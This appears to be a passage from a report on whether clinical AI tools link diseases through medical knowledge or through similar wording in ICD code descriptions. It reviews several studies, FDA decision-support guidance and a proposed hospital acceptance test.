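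*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical explanations for causal faithfulness, meaning whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that affect its answer. Correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, possibly because several findings support a familiar diagnosis, so removing the one the model cites doesn't change the answer. A correct answer with a sensible explanation therefore doesn't show that the stated reasons affected the answer.

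A researcher can test a model's explanation by changing the facts it mentions. Suppose a model predicts kidney disease in a patient with type 2 diabetes and gives years of high blood sugar as the reason. If it makes the same prediction with the same confidence when the patient has had diabetes for two months instead of twenty years, the duration had little effect on the prediction. If the prediction disappears when only the wording of "chronic kidney disease" changes, the wording affected the prediction, even though the explanation never mentioned it.

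## Judging a model for clinical use

A hospital that buys a prediction tool usually can't examine the model's hidden states, and the model's explanations may leave out the influence of wording. But the hospital can work out what mistakes a model would make if it relied on wording, and check for them before using the tool on patients.

### Mistakes that similar wording would cause

The most harmful mistake is probably a missed link between organ systems, because a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion but may never notice a missing one. A model that matches wording would tend to miss these links, since a complication in another organ usually has a name of its own. Coeliac disease, for example, damages the lining of the small bowel, which then absorbs too little iron, so some patients first see a doctor about anaemia. "Coeliac disease" (K90.0) and "Iron deficiency anaemia" (D50) share no words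 and belong to different ICD chapters. Given the anaemia, a model that matched wording would suggest other anaemias instead of coeliac disease.

The same model would also link unrelated diseases with similar names. "Cervical disc disorders" (M50) affect the neck, while "Mild cervical dysplasia" (N87.0) means abnormal cells on the cervix. A false link between them could lead to an unnecessary examination.

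Near-duplicates are harder to catch. "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" (E11) and "Unspecified diabetes mellitus" (E14) have similar names, and one patient's record can contain both codes because one doctor recorded the type and another didn't. The patient has one disease recorded twice, but a model that offered this pair as a new finding would seem to be right, because patient counts would confirm that the codes occur together.

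A model that relies on wording may also give different answers depending on the edition or language of the codes. The NHS's descriptions of acute and chronic kidney disease (N17 and N18) share no words, but the American edition calls N17 "Acute kidney failure", so both of its descriptions contain "kidney". The German descriptions, "Akutes Nierenversagen" and "Chronische Nierenkrankheit", share no whole word, but both contain "Nieren" (kidneys). The model could therefore rate the link between the same two diseases differently in each version.

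These mistakes matter most in the search for new links between diseases, because nobody has a list of correct answers and an odd suggestion can seem interesting rather than wrong. They are also risky when a model suggests missed diagnoses, since omissions go unnoticed. In risk prediction, a model trained on patient records can learn that kidney disease often follows diabetes, regardless of their names, but a chat model without this training can't correct its mistakes this way.

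Matching by similar wording is much less of a problem when a person is searching for related codes. Someone who types "diabetes" into a coding program probably wants E10 to E14, and can skip diabetes insipidus at a glance. It becomes a problem when another program uses the search results as disease links and nobody checks them.

### Results on patients

In 2024, Cui and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could do badly at predicting disease in real patients when it had not been trained for the task. They gave it the names of the diagnoses, drugs and procedures from an earlier visit and asked a yes-or-no question. For MIMIC-III patients, the question was whether the next visit would include a disorder of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol. For patients with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes in CRADLE, a private database of Emory Healthcare in the United States, the question was whether they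 would have cardiovascular disease within a year.

The team then gave a second GPT-4 model a sample of wrong predictions with the true outcomes. This "critic" wrote general advice, which the team added to the first model's prompt. Specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom the model correctly clears, rose sharply:

| | MIMIC-III | CRADLE |
|---|---|---|
| specificity, GPT-4 without examples | 42.6% | 16.8% |
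| specificity, GPT-4 with feedback | 81.4% | 71.7% |
| accuracy, GPT-4 without examples | 51.9% | 24.1% |
| accuracy, GPT-4 with feedback | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| accuracy of always answering "no" | 72.4% | 78.6% |

The last row follows from the share of patients without each outcome. Always answering "no" is useless, because it never finds a patient at risk, but on CRADLE it would have been right more often than GPT-4 with feedback.

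The paper may not have calculated specificity in the usual way. For one GPT-3.5 test on MIMIC-III, it reports an accuracy of 72.4%, a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 50.0% and an F1 of 42.0%. A model that always answered "no" would get these figures if the paper averaged sensitivity and F1 over both answers. By the usual definition, that model's specificity would be 100%, but the paper reports 80.4%. The accuracies don't depend on how the paper defined the other measures.

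The feedback seems mainly to have corrected GPT-4's tendency to answer "yes". One piece of advice was that uncomplicated type 2 diabetes doesn't necessarily lead to cardiovascular disease within a year. In the MIMIC-III task, some patients already had "Disorders of lipoid metabolism" in their history. Since these disorders are often chronic, matching that name with the question would often give the right answer.

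Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, tried to supply medical knowledge through training. They looked for short paths in the PrimeKG knowledge graph between a patient's diagnoses and each of ten diseases. They gave GPT-4o these paths and the true outcome, and had it write a reasoned prediction of whether the disease would appear at the next visit. They then trained two small models on the explanations that reached the right answer.

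Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.67 with 400 training visits from MIMIC-III, and to 0.70 with 1,000. Gemma-7B reached 0.66 in both cases. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.67 and 0.69 with the same numbers of visits, so the language models did little or no better. The graph may have helped, since Llama scored only 0.66 when it trained on 1,000 visits with explanations written without the graph. But similar wording could also have influenced the results through the graph. When an ICD description didn't exactly match a disease name in PrimeKG, the team chose the name with the closest text embedding, provided the cosine similarity was above 0.85, and then had GPT-4o check the match.

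The most successful of these approaches gives the language model a smaller job. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models*, first had a code-only model rank all possible diagnoses for a patient's last recorded visit. Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned for the task, then judged each of the top 20 as present or absent. It saw the patient's age, sex and earlier diagnoses, as well as the code-only model's probability. The final score combines the two:

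score = w × z + (1 − w) × v

Here z is the code-only model's probability, and v is 1 if the language model's output is "present" and 0 if it is "absent". The weight w depends on how well each model had done on that diagnosis before. For one 89-year-old man who had acute respiratory failure, z was 0.428 for that diagnosis. The language model's output was "present", which raised the score to 0.813, so w was about 0.33.

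On MIMIC-IV, the combination did better than either part:

| Method | Recall@20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 32.2% |
| fine-tuned Qwen3-8B alone | 34.4% |
| code-only model alone | 40.5% |
| code-only model with Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 41.3% |
| code-only model with fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 42.4% |

The code-only model accounted for most of the performance. GPT-5.2's score may be too low, because GPT-5.2 had to name diseases without a list of possible codes, and the team matched its answers to codes by text similarity. If the code-only model ranks a rare complication 200th, the language model never receives it, so the method can't recover most links that are missing from the records.

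None of these gains shows whether the language models used medical knowledge or similar wording. All three studies gave the models disease names, and none tested whether changing the names would change the predictions.

### When good predictions are not enough

Many clinicians would say that how a model reaches a prediction doesn't matter if the prediction is reliable. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it is effective. By the same reasoning, a hospital should judge a tool by its results on patients, whether or not the tool contains any knowledge of disease mechanisms.

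Some evidence suggests that simple associations can predict as well as a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of representing a patient's record in 15 prediction tasks at an American health system. A program that used counts of medical codes, along with measured values and broader disease categories, had an average AUROC of 0.777. Text embeddings from Qwen3, the language model, and a code-only model both scored 0.769. The first program's lead was larger on the six tasks that involved a new diagnosis, where it scored 0.758, against 0.714 for Qwen3 and 0.707 for the code-only model, although the margins of error overlapped.

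This is a good argument for patients who resemble those in the validation data. It is weaker for a new population. When Wang, Vinh and colleagues tried their models on CRADLE without further training, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.40 to as much as 0.77, but the AUROC for both models stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. The models had learned to answer "no" more often, but not to distinguish patients who would become ill from those who wouldn't.

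A rare disease may have too few patients to validate a model's suggestions. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a hospital with 50,000 patients can expect about five cases. Wang, Li and colleagues found that every method they compared did much worse on the rarer 80% of diagnoses than on the most common 20%. For a very rare disease, a known mechanism may be the only good reason to trust a suggestion.

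A change of vocabulary can also make earlier results irrelevant. In the comparison by Hegselmann and colleagues, the code-only model could use only 16% of the codes in UK Biobank because it hadn't learned the rest. Qwen3 could read all the descriptions and did significantly better on 6 of 25 predictions, with no clear difference on the others. When the team restricted Qwen3 to the codes that the code-only model knew, it did better on only 2.

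Reading descriptions can be an advantage, and tEHR also predicted hospital outcomes better with them than without. Removing all text would prevent errors from similar names, but it would discard the information that lets a model handle unfamiliar codes. Keeping the text and testing for these errors makes more sense.

### Disease links that pass into other tools

Mistakes about disease links can spread, because developers already use links stated by language models to build other tools. *CLIMB*, the September 2026 test of diagnosis in patients with several conditions, is an example. Half of its simulated patients have combinations of diseases based on real children's consultations. For the other half, a language model estimated how many times more often each pair of diseases occurs together than chance would predict. The program that creates the patients then picks each further disease d with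 a probability proportional to

P(d) × ℓ(d, d₁) × ℓ(d, d₂) × …

P(d) is how common disease d is, and each ℓ is the language model's factor for d and a disease the patient already has. If two diseases are equally common but have factors of 4 and 1, the program picks the one with the higher factor four times as often. If similar names inflated a factor, the program would create too many patients with that combination of diseases. A model with the same bias could then do well on the test because it also overestimates how often those diseases occur together.

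The developers acknowledge that the factors aren't direct observations, but their main result doesn't depend on the factors. None of the six models identified the exact set of diseases in more than 10% of the interactive cases, either overall or in the half based on real consultations.

### What US guidance expects clinicians to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software is exempt under a 2016 law. Exempt software must meet four conditions, including that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

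For software to meet this condition, FDA recommends a plain-language description of its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because clinicians wouldn't have time for a proper review. FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, for example by overlooking a problem because the computer didn't mention it.

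These recommendations are not binding, and they include no test of whether the stated reasons produced the prediction. A clinician could therefore approve a medically sound explanation for a link the model made because the diagnoses had similar names. Two clinicians reviewed 115 cases for Wang, Vinh and colleagues and preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's for medical correctness 98.3% of the time. This shows that the explanations were better, but not that the model used them to reach its answers.

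More specific rules may follow. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which includes chat models. The paper isn't draft guidance, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that an FDA official has said formal guidance is the goal. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper raises the possibility of testing such devices somewhat as doctors are tested in training, and of monitoring both the underlying language model and the finished product. By early November, FDA had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

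### An acceptance procedure

Until then, a hospital can run its own test of whether a model relies on wording. It should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results, because almost any score can look acceptable afterwards. The figures below are illustrative.

1. Compare the tool with a text-only baseline, a program that ranks pairs of diagnoses by shared words or by the closeness of their embeddings. Stop if the tool is no better than this program at finding real links between diseases whose descriptions share no words.

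2. Test the tool on the hospital's own past patients, using records that played no part in its training. Count only diagnoses that weren't already in the patient's record, so that the tool gets no credit for repeating them. Stop if it does no better than a simple model based on counts of codes, or if it raises more false alarms than staff can check. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and the tool detects 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it will raise 107 alarms, and only 8 will be right.

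3. Try decoy pairs, along with other unlinked pairs that match them in ICD chapter and frequency but share no words. Stop if the tool accepts clearly more of the decoys, for example 15% against 5%. With 200 pairs of each kind, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

4. Reword the diagnoses, using synonyms that clinicians have approved and the model recognises. Stop if the answers change more than they do when the hospital repeats the same questions unchanged. For a risk score, also set a limit on the size of the change. If a patient's risk falls from 12% to 6% because "chronic renal failure" has replaced "chronic kidney disease", the new wording could change the treatment.

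5. Check the results separately by age, sex, ethnic group, language of the record and how common the disease is. A good average can hide a serious failure. If the tool finds 85% of 900 cases in one group but only 40% of 100 cases in another, it still finds 80.5% overall. Don't use it for any group in which it misses too many cases, or in which there are too few cases to tell.

6. Keep a fixed set of past patients and run the tool on them again whenever the hospital changes its codes or descriptions, or the supplier updates the model. Suspend the tool if the predictions change substantially although the patients' data differ only in wording. The drop can be large, as it was for PORTER with random vectors when the events in its records had new names.
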